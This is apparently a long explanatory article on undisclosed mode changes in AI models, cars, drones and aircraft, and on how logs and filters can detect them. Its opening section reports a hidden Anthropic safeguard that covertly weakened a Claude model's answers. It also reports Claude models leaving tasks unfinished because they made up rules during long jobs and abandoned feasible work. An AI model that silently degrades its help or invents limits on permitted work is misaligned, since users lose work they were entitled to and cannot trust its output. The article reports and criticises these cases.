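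Anthropic said it added the safeguard because it was worried about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own, possibly without comparable protections. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcement through safeguards would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a later statement in which the company said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one. Someone who sees a refusal can reword the request until it passes, learning more about where the boundary lies with each attempt. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said that it could target a hidden one more narrowly, and so release the model quickly with very few false positives.

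Much of this is plausible, but it applies equally to honest users. A researcher whose request the classifier wrongly flagged could not reword it, complain or switch to another model, because they would not know about the flag. Users also report fewer false positives when these are hidden, which makes a low error rate harder to confirm.

Critics objected to both the withheld help and the concealment. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, said the restriction would slow scientific work that depends on AI. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports both criticisms, along with that of Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who wrote that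 the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, focused on the concealment, writing that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user is "categorically misaligned". Others feared that researchers could no longer benchmark the model, since a hidden limit would contaminate the scores. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to want others using its model to build frontier systems, but still called the original policy a serious mistake.

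The concealment also affected people whose requests the safeguard never touched. If 5% of ordinary answers are disappointing, a million requests would produce about 50,000 poor answers, compared with 300 that Anthropic weakened. A user with a poor answer would almost always be wrong to blame the safeguard, but could never rule it out. Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* quotes an early complaint that shows the difficulty. The research firm SemiAnalysis said that moderation filters were already catching its work on running models efficiently, but the hidden safeguard displayed no filter, so the firm may have run into one of the visible ones.

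Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after the release, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It now treats these requests like the others. In its apps, a flagged request goes to the latest Opus model, and a notice names the model that answered. On the API, the service blocks the request and returns a reason. Developers can also opt in to an automatic fallback, which is recorded in the response. Users are now notified and customers' logs get an entry, neither of which happened under the original design. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that the change would cause more false alarms, at least at first. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

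The fallback still affects measurements of the model. On a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, for a combined 22.0%. Those figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the gap does not show exactly how much performance the fallback loses.

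Anthropic kept some information about the old safeguard in the revised system card, whose changelog lists the replacement. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what the company describes as apparent distress. The launched version did not increase the signs of distress. Interfering with a model while it runs can evidently affect more than the targeted ability, and in this case the company found the side effect before release.

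The episode was still affecting trust in November. Users complained that Claude was leaving tasks unfinished, and some accused Anthropic of training it to sabotage their work. The company denied this on 28 November, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) ("Anthropic denies training Claude to sabotage users"). Its representative Edwin Arbus again called the hidden June safeguard a mistake, and said the unfinished tasks might come from excessive caution, in which Claude makes up rules during long jobs and then follows them too strictly. Anthropic had seen the same behaviour in its own work, and in models without the latest training changes.

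Anthropic's tests found that Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying architecture with Fable 5.2, stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions on open research tasks. On coding, it left feasible work undone in 6 to 13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic had also deliberately limited some of the newer models' abilities in AI development, but said that this should not affect ordinary programming. Users can't tell whether a task was abandoned because of excessive caution or a deliberate limit. Arbus asked affected users to send their session identifiers so that the company could investigate. This may settle individual cases, but users still have to rely on Anthropic's account.

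### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Anthropic at least described its hidden safeguard in a public document. The Silent Updates Scorecard (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) assesses more broadly what providers tell outsiders. It covers nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

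The researchers call an update silent when no disclosure links the change to a named version and a date. The Fable 5 safeguard would probably not count as silent, since Anthropic described it in the document for that version on the day of release. The definition covers only what the public can find out, so an update can fall outside it even if users are not told when the change affects an answer.

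The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, model retirement and the link between safety tests and served models. A provider can earn up to 37 points, or 35 if it has no comparable chatbot. Four more questions apply to hosts. One rater scored everything from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source and a quotation for each score. Where a page had changed, the rater used archived copies from one, three, six and twelve months earlier. When no provider satisfied a question, the rater searched for counterexamples before accepting the zero.

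The nine providers averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest with 23, and Meta lowest with 8. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals.

| What outsiders can find or do | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Find a version or date in model names | 9 |
| Read numerical safety results | 7 |
| Choose a documented snapshot that will not change | 5 |
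| Look up which snapshot each alias currently means | 2 |
| Find the exact snapshot named in a safety evaluation | 1, in part |
| Match the model being served to its safety evaluation | 0 |

Anthropic is the partial exception. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated snapshots, but the card does not specify which snapshot produced which result. Even if the names matched exactly, outsiders would still have to trust that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the name were the ones the company tested.

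The hosts scored more evenly, with six of the seven meeting three of the four criteria and Fireworks AI meeting two. Only Together AI publishes the precision at which it serves each model. Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code computed from the files, and keeps old versions available, so a tester who records the hash can return to the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that fixed, identifiable versions are practical, and that most companies could offer more than they do. Their argument is weaker for companies that keep their weights secret and run many filters and routers around them, since a hash of the model's files would not cover the filters and routers.

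The scorecard's main limitation is that one person did all the scoring. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so the level of agreement between raters is unknown. This matters most for the totals, where a few judgement calls can reorder the middle of the table. The finding that nobody can match a served model to its evaluation is more reliable, because one counterexample would refute it and the rater looked for one. The scorecard also measures what providers disclose, not how they behave. Meta's low score partly reflects restricted access to its API during the study, and a company with a poor score may have changed its models less often than one with a good score.

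A model's terms of service may restrict outsiders who would rather test it themselves. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either directly or through competing-products clauses that could cover it. Cohere, which earned the highest percentage on the scorecard, prohibits benchmarking outright. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a competing-products clause, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

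## What recorders keep and what they lose

A customer who suspects that a hosted model has changed usually has only the log that their own software kept. Owners of cars and drones are better placed, because the vehicle carries a recorder, and regulators specify much of what a car's recorder must store. Even so, a recorder can miss a change of mode if it takes readings too rarely, saves data only when triggered, overwrites old data, or has no field that names the mode.

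### Slow sampling

Suppose a system enters a mode for d seconds and a logger records the current mode every T seconds. If d is shorter than T, the log records the episode only if the next reading comes within d seconds of its start. If the episode is equally likely to start at any point between two readings, the probability of this is d/T. An episode of 0.8 seconds, sampled every 5 seconds, therefore appears in the log 0.8/5 = 16% of the time. If d is at least T, the episode always appears in the log.

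The lane-centring dropout in the earlier example lasted five seconds, and the log had a row every ten seconds. If the log had included a field for lane centring, it would have had a 50% chance of showing the dropout. Rows at 5 and 15 seconds, for instance, would have shown it.

Repeated episodes are easier to catch. If the 0.8-second episode happens ten times at unrelated moments, the chance that the log shows at least one is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 83%. But the log will over-represent long episodes. Suppose a function drops out 100 times for half a second and 100 times for four and a half seconds. A reading every 5 seconds will catch about 10 of the short dropouts and 90 of the long ones, so short dropouts will seem rare. The length of each episode is also uncertain, because a single reading in the unusual mode shows only that the episode lasted less than 2T, or ten seconds here.

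The formula fails if the readings follow the same clock as the mode changes. A device that recalibrates for the first 0.8 seconds of every minute and logs its mode as each minute begins will appear to be recalibrating all the time. If it logs its mode 30 seconds into each minute instead, it will appear never to recalibrate.

A logger that writes a row whenever the mode changes avoids these problems, and it needs little space if changes are rare. But its designers have to decide in advance which changes to log.

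### Crash triggers and overwriting

A car's event data recorder keeps the last few seconds of readings in temporary memory, where each new reading replaces the oldest. It copies them to permanent memory only when something triggers it. Under UN Regulation No 160, the triggers are a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, the firing of an airbag or other single-use restraint, and the activation of a pedestrian-protection system such as a pop-up bonnet.

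The US speed threshold is the same, and a collision with a pedestrian may not reach it. If an 1,800 kg car hits a 75 kg person at 50 km/h, the impact slows the car by about 2 km/h. Hard braking in the same 150 milliseconds slows it by about another 4 km/h, so the total is still below the 8 km/h threshold. The insurers' institute IIHS suggested to NHTSA that automatic emergency braking should also trigger the recorder, but NHTSA replied that this was outside the scope of its rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) lists a proposal to add such a trigger to the UN regulation.

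The recorder can also overwrite data it has saved. The UN regulation requires it to lock an event in which an airbag fired, but newer events can replace unlocked ones, normally starting with the oldest. Suppose lane centring cuts out and the car scrapes a barrier hard enough to trigger the recorder but not the airbags. If the recorder has room for two such events, two more are enough to erase the record of the scrape, which may happen before the driver reports the problem.

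### What American recorders must store

The US rules (Part 563) do not require carmakers to install a recorder, but nearly all do. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 have one that complies. The original rules require two readings a second for the last five seconds before a crash, which gives eleven readings of each variable. Recorders must log speed, throttle and braking. Carmakers that also record engine speed, anti-lock braking, stability control or steering must do so in the same format.

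A recorder that takes two readings a second can miss a driver's brief action. By the sampling formula, it would record a 0.3-second brake tap 60% of the time. It may also read different variables at different moments. A value labelled one second before the crash may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself, so an investigator may not be able to tell whether the driver braked before or after turning the wheel.

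Five seconds of data before a crash is often too little. Researchers at Virginia Tech, working for NHTSA, found that five-second records missed the start of evasive steering in 64% of intersection crashes, 80% of rear-end crashes and 88% of road-departure crashes. They estimated that 20 seconds would cover the driver's actions before the crash in 90% of cases. In December 2024 NHTSA therefore extended the period to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or 201 readings of each variable. Carmakers objected. General Motors said that eight seconds was more than enough, and an SAE committee said that the added seconds would almost always show steady driving. But steady driving can still help investigate a silent change, because it shows how the car behaved beforehand.

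The extension was to apply from September 2027, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) replaced that date with a phase-in. A quarter of each large maker's vehicles with recorders must comply from 1 September 2028, half from September 2029, three quarters from September 2030 and all from 1 September 2031. Small makers have until 2032. The industry had warned that some companies would switch their recorders off if they could not redesign them in time. NHTSA did not share that concern in 2024, but in 2026 it gave the risk as a reason for the delay. The group Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety opposed the change, noting that full compliance would come more than a decade after the deadline Congress had set for the rule.

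Neither version requires the recorder to store whether driver assistance was on. Many commenters asked NHTSA to add this in 2024. It agreed that more data might help investigators, but said that Congress had asked only about the length of the recording. Some makers already store the status of adaptive cruise control voluntarily. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, warned that makers short of memory might drop driver-assistance status to make room for a record four times as long. NHTSA accepted that some might have to reallocate memory.

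NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) examines a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which a Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane and hit a barrier at about 71 mph. The event data from this crash and from Tesla crashes in Culver City and Delray Beach did not show whether Autopilot was engaged, so investigators relied on Carlog, a separate log that Tesla keeps. Many cars with similar systems have no equivalent log, and no commercial tool could read such logs.

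After an earlier fatal Tesla crash, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that the Department of Transportation define the data investigators need, and that NHTSA have carmakers record it. NHTSA preferred voluntary action until the industry agreed on a standard. By 2020 the department had not replied, and the NTSB classified the responses to both recommendations as unacceptable.

### Recorders that name the mode

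European cars must store more about the mode. The current version of Regulation 160 requires cars with adaptive cruise control or any of several categories of automatic steering, including lane keeping, to record the status of those systems. The steering status can be "faulted", "off", "on but not controlling" or "on – actively controlling", so the record distinguishes stand-by from active lane centring.

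The record still covers only five seconds at two readings a second. That would probably have been enough to capture the switch in most of the 55 steering-override crashes described earlier. In up to 12 of them, every row would have shown that the steering was not controlling the car, so the record would not have shown when it stopped. The cause would be missing in all 55, because the status field has no place for it. The regulation's steering categories also may not cover newer systems. They predate Regulation 171 on driver assistance, and the 2026 proposal would clarify that they exclude systems approved under it.

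DSSAD, the separate UN recorder for automated driving, logs changes as they happen instead of sampling. Regulation 157 requires it in cars with an automated lane-keeping system, which drives the car and asks the person at the wheel to take over when necessary. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

The recorder must log each activation and deactivation, including whether the driver used the switch or overrode the system with the steering, accelerator or brake. It must log every request to take over and its cause, such as a planned motorway exit, an absent driver or a system failure. It must also log emergency manoeuvres, severe failures, collisions, any reduction or suppression of the driver's input, and the controlled stop that the car makes if nobody responds. Each entry has a date, a time and a way to identify the software version.

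An override like those in the Autopilot crashes would therefore leave an entry that gives the cause. The clock only has to be accurate to one second, so an abort half a second before impact could have the same timestamp as the impact, but the regulation requires the record to preserve the order of such entries.

UN guidance for other kinds of automated driving goes further. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* adds continuous data from around a collision, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information. Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car's display must show when the system was activated and deactivated, and anyone entitled to the data must be able to retrieve it through a publicly standardised interface. That would help with undisclosed changes because owners could get the basic facts without asking the maker.

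China's standard, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026. It similarly requires entries when an automated system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or begins a controlled stop. It also requires data from around a collision. Neither this standard nor Regulation 157 covers assistance that a driver supervises. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, the carmakers' representative in a UN working party said that DSSAD was not for driver assistance, and the group's co-chair agreed.

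The US has no such recorder requirement. A group at the engineering organisation IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt its standard for one, arguing that the recorder would show whether a human or the machine was driving. NHTSA declined because the request went beyond the rule under discussion, but it is taking part in UN work on global rules.

| Recorder | When it saves data | Compulsory record of the mode | Supervised driver assistance |
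|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 563, original | Crash: 5 s, 2 readings a second | None | Only if the maker chooses |
| US Part 563, extended (2028–2031) | Crash: 20 s, 10 readings a second | None | Only if the maker chooses |
| UN Regulation 160, current version | Crash: 5 s, 2 readings a second | Status of speed control and steering | Yes, with doubt about newer systems |
| UN Regulation 157 | Each listed change | Change, cause and time | No |
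| China GB 44497-2024 | Each listed change, and collisions | Change and time | No |

### Gaps in telemetry

Telemetry can preserve data that the car would overwrite, but most crash data never reaches the maker. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation found that Tesla largely received data only from crashes in which an explosive charge had deployed an airbag, tightened a seat belt or raised the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. Airbags deployed in only 18% of police-reported US crashes in 2021. If airbags were the only trigger, Tesla's automatic data would miss about four in five such crashes. The share missed is probably somewhat lower, because a belt can tighten in a crash where no airbag deploys.

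Telemetry also misses some severe crashes. The car needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to report anything, and NHTSA found crashes on Autopilot that Tesla had not learned of through telemetry. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators wrote that data had reportedly failed to arrive after several fatal crashes. They asked whether the agency had evaluated the effect of such gaps on Tesla's safety statistics.

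Most of the other carmakers NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes, so they may have had even less information than Tesla. A simple comparison of reported crashes would have made Tesla look worse because it had better telemetry, and NHTSA said it did not rely on such a comparison.

Data can also be hard to find after it arrives. Engineers count the crashes that happened with FSD on by searching a database for the right label, so they miss any crash whose label is missing or wrong. The labelling limits that Tesla described to NHTSA may have hidden crashes in this way. If they did so in only parts of the period under investigation, as NHTSA thought possible, an apparent rise in crashes after a software update might only reflect better labelling.

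Even with access to Tesla's data, NHTSA set aside 131 crashes as indeterminate in its Autopilot review. For crashes reported after August 2022 where it had no video or logs, it used Tesla's list of the available material to decide how confident to be in its assessment.

### Changes that no one wrote code to log

The logs of small drones often record the flight mode, but they describe the vehicle rather than the program flying it. ArduPilot's log contains the aircraft's position and attitude, its battery voltage, its settings, and each change of flight mode with a code for the reason. It does not contain the path the program took through its instructions. If the battery falls below its limit and the failsafe does not start, the log will show the low voltage and the unchanged mode, but not whether the program skipped the check or made it and got the wrong answer. The 2020 paper on MAYDAY presents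 a tool for investigating drone accidents that is intended to fill this gap.

Industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and production lines, may not log even a change of mode. They typically have a run mode, in which they carry out their program, and a program mode, in which an engineer can replace it. A key on the front or a network command switches between them. The American non-profit MITRE lists changing the mode as technique T0858 in ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' methods, and warns that not all devices raise an alarm when this happens.

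A controller's mode can matter a great deal. In 2017 attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Someone had left the controllers' keys in the program position, which allowed the attackers to load their own code. The controllers kept working in that position, so the plant's temperature and pressure readings did not reveal where the keys were set.

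A log entry exists only if a programmer wrote a log statement, the line of code that produces it. *Be Conservative* (Yuan et al., 2012) examined 250 randomly chosen failures in five widely used programs. More than half were hard to diagnose from the existing logs. Most of the unlogged failures had shown a common warning sign, such as an error returned by the operating system, that the program could have logged. The paper's tool, Errlog, adds log statements at such points and slows the program by only 1.4%. In a controlled study, programmers who had the added entries found the cause in about 61% less time.

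A log that records only errors would miss most silent mode changes, because a mode change that works as designed produces no error. *Where Do Developers Log?* (Fu et al., 2014), a study of two large Microsoft systems, found that some log statements report unexpected situations, such as exceptions and failed checks, and others mark important points in normal operation. A routine mode switch is part of normal operation, so it gets an entry only if a programmer thought it important enough. Transcripts of AI agents can also be incomplete because the provider withholds some of the model's reasoning.

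### What logging costs

Programmers also leave out log statements because each one takes computing time. Suppose a drone's control program runs 400 times a second, which gives it 2.5 milliseconds for each cycle. If composing one log entry takes 10 microseconds, 50 entries take half a millisecond, or a fifth of the cycle. Saving them to a memory card can take far longer, because a card may pause for a tenth of a second, or 40 cycles. Autopilots therefore put entries in a buffer and let a separate task write them to the card. If the buffer fills, entries are lost. PX4 marks these losses in its log, so an investigator can see that something is missing.

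Recording the program's whole path would produce much more data. A processor that executes 400 million instructions a second, one in ten of them a branch, takes 40 million branches a second. Even at one bit per branch, the log would grow by 5 megabytes a second, about 50 times as fast as the 30-megabyte PX4 log of a five-minute flight. *Log20* (Xu Zhao and colleagues, 2017) describes a compromise for ordinary software, a method that places log statements where they best distinguish one path from another, within a slowdown that the user sets.

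Establishing what the mode is also takes time. Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate?*, describe an automated car as a network of computers and sensors that may have different information at the same moment. One camera may have detected a pedestrian while another has not, and reconciling the two takes time. Loggers can similarly either save each message immediately or wait for the computers to agree. If the camera's computer loses the lane 150 milliseconds before the steering computer responds, a logger that saves immediately will briefly hold contradictory modes, while one that waits may lose the entry if the car crashes first.

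In cars, the recorder usually shares a processor with the airbag controller. NHTSA proposed an eight-second record in 2004 but settled on five seconds in 2006, partly to avoid overloading the processor and losing data. A 20-second record also needs more reserve power, because a crash can cut the car's power supply before the recorder has copied everything to permanent memory.

NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the longer record would need about 1.33 kilobytes of extra memory for each crash event and cost between $0.87 and $2.20 per vehicle. The industry's average estimate was $5.40. General Motors said its record of each event would grow from about 720 bytes to 8,260, but it counted all 46 variables it stores before a crash, while the rule covers at most seven. At one byte per reading, as NHTSA assumes, recording the status of driver assistance would add about 200 bytes. Memory is therefore a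 weak reason to leave that status out of a new recorder, although it may be a constraint on an old one that is already full.

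## Inferring the mode from other signals

When a recorder does not store the mode, an investigator has to infer it from recorded signals such as speed, braking and steering. This works only if the car would have left a different record in a different mode, which engineers can check in advance. If the record favours one mode without proving it, engineers can still estimate the mode.

### When a log can settle the question

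One approach describes a system as an automaton, a finite set of states linked by events. The log records only the observable events, and a silent mode change is an unobservable one. In 1995 Meera Sampath and colleagues at the University of Michigan defined a system as diagnosable if there is a number n such that, once the hidden change has occurred and n more events have followed, every run of the system that fits the log contains the change. Someone reading the log can then be sure that the change has happened.

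According to *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010), a system is not diagnosable if, however long one waits after a hidden change, some run with the change and some run without it still produce identical logs. Because the automaton has finitely many states, two such runs must eventually return to a pair of states they have already been in, and they can then repeat that loop forever. The test is therefore to look for two endless runs, one with the change and one without, that produce identical logs.

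Suppose a car slows down for each bend and then resumes its set speed, and the log records "slow" and "resume". Between bends, lane centring may drop out permanently without being logged. The first row of the table shows that the log is the same either way, so the car is not diagnosable. A longer log would not help an investigator detect the dropout.

Suppose a sensor also records when the driver turns the wheel, and that the driver always turns it in a bend when lane centring is off and never when it is on.

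| Log | Lane centring stays on | Lane centring drops out before the first bend |
|---|---|---|
| Speed events only | slow, resume, slow, resume … | slow, resume, slow, resume … |
| Speed events and driver steering | slow, resume, slow, resume … | slow, steer, resume, slow, steer, resume … |

The sensor makes the car diagnosable with n = 2, because the two log entries after a dropout are "slow" and "steer", and "steer" never appears in a run without a dropout.

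While the car is running, an observer can keep a list of the states that fit the log so far. Before a bend, the list contains both "on" and "off", because lane centring might have dropped out a moment ago. The entry "slow" leaves both on the list. If "steer" follows, only "off" remains. If "resume" follows instead, lane centring was still on in the bend, but it might have dropped out since. On a trip without a dropout, the observer therefore never becomes certain of the present mode. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) explains that the system is still diagnosable unless the uncertainty can continue indefinitely after a change.

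The same log can also be used to prove that lane centring was working, which a maker accused of a dropout might want to do. If "slow" and "resume" follow some moment with no "steer" between them, lane centring was on at that moment. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, credits Wang, Yoo and Lafortune with showing in 2007 that the ability to prove a dropout and the ability to prove that there was none always go together when one observer has the whole log. When the evidence is divided, for example between a maker's telemetry and an owner's dashcam, and each holder has to reach a conclusion alone, the holders might always be able to prove a dropout but not always that there was none.

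The repair assumes that drivers don't steer while the system is steering, but many keep their hands on the wheel and steer along with it. If a driver turns the wheel in every bend, both logs read "slow, steer, resume" and the car is no longer diagnosable. A sensor on the car's own steering motor would be more reliable, because the driver cannot produce its signal.

n also counts events, not seconds, so on a long straight road the two entries that reveal a dropout might take half an hour to arrive. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) assumes that the system cannot repeat a loop of unlogged events, because such a loop could run forever without producing a log entry.

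That paper also separates diagnosability from isolatability, the ability to tell within a limited number of events which type of fault occurred. Suppose lane centring can drop out either because the markings fade or because the driver overrides it, and the car behaves the same way afterwards. The steering sensor in the example reveals either dropout at the next bend, but not which one occurred. To find the cause, an investigator needs a record from the moment of the change, such as the force on the steering wheel.

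A program can check a model for diagnosability by running two copies of the automaton side by side, letting only one undergo the hidden change and keeping their logs equal. If it finds a loop that the pair can follow for ever, the system is not diagnosable. The computation is fairly light, growing roughly with the square of the number of states, but that number can be enormous. Ten components with four states each have about a million combinations, or about a trillion pairs. Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1996), in *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models*, proposed the approach for large, complex systems, where writing an accurate model can be harder than running the test. If the model leaves out something the system can do, a proof of diagnosability does not apply to the real system.

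### Modes that move the same way

A car also moves continuously, and its path can reveal the mode even if the log contains no events. This requires the modes to produce distinguishable trajectories, which is the counterpart of the earlier condition. Each mode has a rule that determines the car's next position from its current position and inputs such as a bend in the road. Two modes are indistinguishable over a stretch of readings if, given the same inputs, each could have produced those readings from some possible starting position.

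In a simplified car, lane centring halves the distance from the middle of the lane every second, and without it the distance stays the same. If the car starts 40 centimetres off centre, readings at one-second intervals are 40, 20, 10 and 5 with lane centring on, and 40 every time with it off. If the car starts exactly in the middle of a straight road, every reading is zero in both modes, so more readings will not help distinguish them.

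A bend can reveal whether lane centring is on. Suppose the bend pushes the car outwards by 10 centimetres a second. Starting from the middle of the lane, the car is 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 centimetres out after each of the first four seconds if lane centring is on, and 10, 20, 30 and 40 if it is off. A camera with a typical error of 10 centimetres can't tell the modes apart after two seconds, but has a fair chance after four. In a bend a tenth as strong, the difference after four seconds is only about 2 centimetres, so the camera would need much longer. Drivers in the simulator study by Mole and colleagues had similar difficulty with mild steering failures.

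A driver who steers well can also hide the change of mode. If the driver halves the car's distance from the lane centre every second, as lane centring would, the car's path is the same in both modes. Investigators then need a signal that shows who is steering, in addition to the car's path.

### Updating the probability with each reading

When the readings are noisy, the practical question is how likely each mode is. A filter, in this sense, is a procedure that keeps a probability for every mode and updates it with each new reading. It needs two things from a model of the system: T(i→j), the probability that mode i changes to mode j between readings, and L(j), how likely the new reading is if the system is in mode j. The new probability of mode j is

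new P(j) = L(j) × [T(1→j) × P(1) + T(2→j) × P(2) + …] ÷ C

The sum in square brackets is the probability of mode j before the reading arrives, allowing for a mode change since the last reading. The filter multiplies this probability by L(j), then divides by C, the total of these products over all modes, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose lane centring is certainly on at the start, fails with probability 0.01 each second, and does not come back on. A reading arrives every second, and each is five times more likely if lane centring is off than if it is on. The car's position in the lane might give such a ratio. If the model predicts that the car will be 0 centimetres off centre with lane centring on and 30 with it off, with a typical error of 15, a reading of 27 centimetres is about five times more likely with lane centring off.

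If p is the current probability of "off", the formula takes two steps:

q = p + 0.01 × (1 − p)

new p = 5q ÷ (5q + 1 − q)

In the first second, q is 0.01 and p becomes 0.05 ÷ 1.04, or about 0.05. In the next, q is 0.058 and p becomes about 0.23. The table shows the rest. Its last column gives the estimate of the mode in each second, made after all five readings have arrived.

| Second | "Off" before the reading | "Off" after the reading | "Off" in that second, given all five readings |
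|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The filter takes five seconds to reach 95% confidence, which would have been too late in most of the override crashes that NHTSA examined closely. In the bend described at the start, the tyre reaches the line after about two seconds, when the filter's confidence is 23%. An alarm at that level would come in time, but if the model is right, about three in four such alarms would be false.

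The assumed failure rate is about fifty times the rate that AAA observed, but using AAA's rate only raises the time to reach 95% confidence from five seconds to seven. The strength of each reading matters more. If each reading were only twice as likely under "off", the original example would take ten seconds.

Five seconds is also nearly the best case, because every reading favours the same mode. Suppose instead that a sensor reports "drifting" half the time when lane centring is off and a tenth of the time when it is on. A "drifting" reading is five times as likely when lane centring is off, but half the readings after a dropout will be "steady", which slightly favours "on". The filter would need about fifteen seconds on average.

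The last column comes from smoothing, which uses later readings to revise earlier estimates. After the first reading alone, the probability that lane centring was off was 0.05. Adding the next four readings raises the estimate for that same second to 0.78, because a dropout at the start explains all five. Smoothing also helps investigators date the change, which may show whether it came before or after a warning.

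In practice, a filter has to estimate the car's position and heading as well as its mode. Engineers often use a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position, compares it with the reading and corrects its estimate. Each mode needs its own Kalman filter because the car moves differently in each. In principle, every possible sequence of modes also needs its own, and with two modes there are more than a thousand sequences after ten readings and about a billion billion after sixty.

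The interacting-multiple-model filter, published by Henk Blom and Yaakov Bar-Shalom in 1988 and used to track manoeuvring aircraft, avoids this by keeping one Kalman filter per mode and blending their estimates before each reading. The filter for mode j starts from an average in which mode i's estimate has a weight proportional to T(i→j) × P(i). After two seconds in the example, the "off" filter would take about 97% of its starting estimate from itself and 3% from the "on" filter, to allow for a dropout in the next second. Blending discards some information about the past, but the computation per reading stays the same however long the drive.

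### Confident and wrong

The formula treats each reading as independent evidence. If a crosswind pushes the car sideways for five seconds while lane centring is on, the filter receives five readings that look like a dropout, and its dropout probability again reaches 0.98. But all five readings come from the same gust, so together they may provide little more evidence than a single reading, which would justify a probability of only about 0.2.

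Sampling faster makes this worse. Ten readings of the gust in one second would multiply the filter's odds of a dropout by nearly ten million. The model could treat the wind as persisting from one reading to the next. A cruder remedy is to give each reading less weight, for example by taking the fifth root of its likelihood ratio, so that five readings count as one. The filter would then be slower to recognise a real dropout whose readings were independent.

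A wrong assumption about how modes change can be just as harmful. The filter above assumes that lane centring never resumes once it is off. If lane centring is off for a minute, with every reading favouring "off", and then resumes, the filter needs nearly another minute of readings favouring "on" before "on" becomes the more likely mode. If the model allows a 5% chance of return each second, the filter needs two readings.

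The filter also divides all its probability among the modes on its list. Suppose a tyre bursts and the car is 90 centimetres from the centre of the lane. "Off" predicted 30 centimetres and "on" predicted 0. Neither fits, but the reading is about 22,000 times more likely under "off", so the filter reports a dropout with near certainty. The only sign of another cause is that the reading is very unlikely under both modes. Detecting behaviour that matches no known mode needs a separate alarm.

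### How investigators identified MCAS on Lion Air flight 610

The pilots of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, faced the same problem in 2018 because they did not know about MCAS, a function that neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned. MCAS pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acts when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, appears too high. The aircraft crashed into the sea about eleven minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October, killing all 189 people on board.

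The flight data recorder held 1,790 parameters and about 69 hours of data from 19 flights. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the relevant parameters, including automatic nose-down trim commands, the pilots' electric trim commands, trim position, both angle-of-attack sensors, flaps, autopilot, airspeed, altitude and control column force. None of the parameters it describes is a flag for MCAS, so the log was sparse despite its size.

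KNKT's *2018 035 PK LQP Preliminary Report* (2018), from the month after the crash, describes the data only in terms of what the recorder stored. Its findings record ten seconds of "automatic aircraft nose down (AND) trim" after the flaps retracted, followed by nose-up trim from the crew, but do not name MCAS. The final report attributes the same ten-second command to MCAS.

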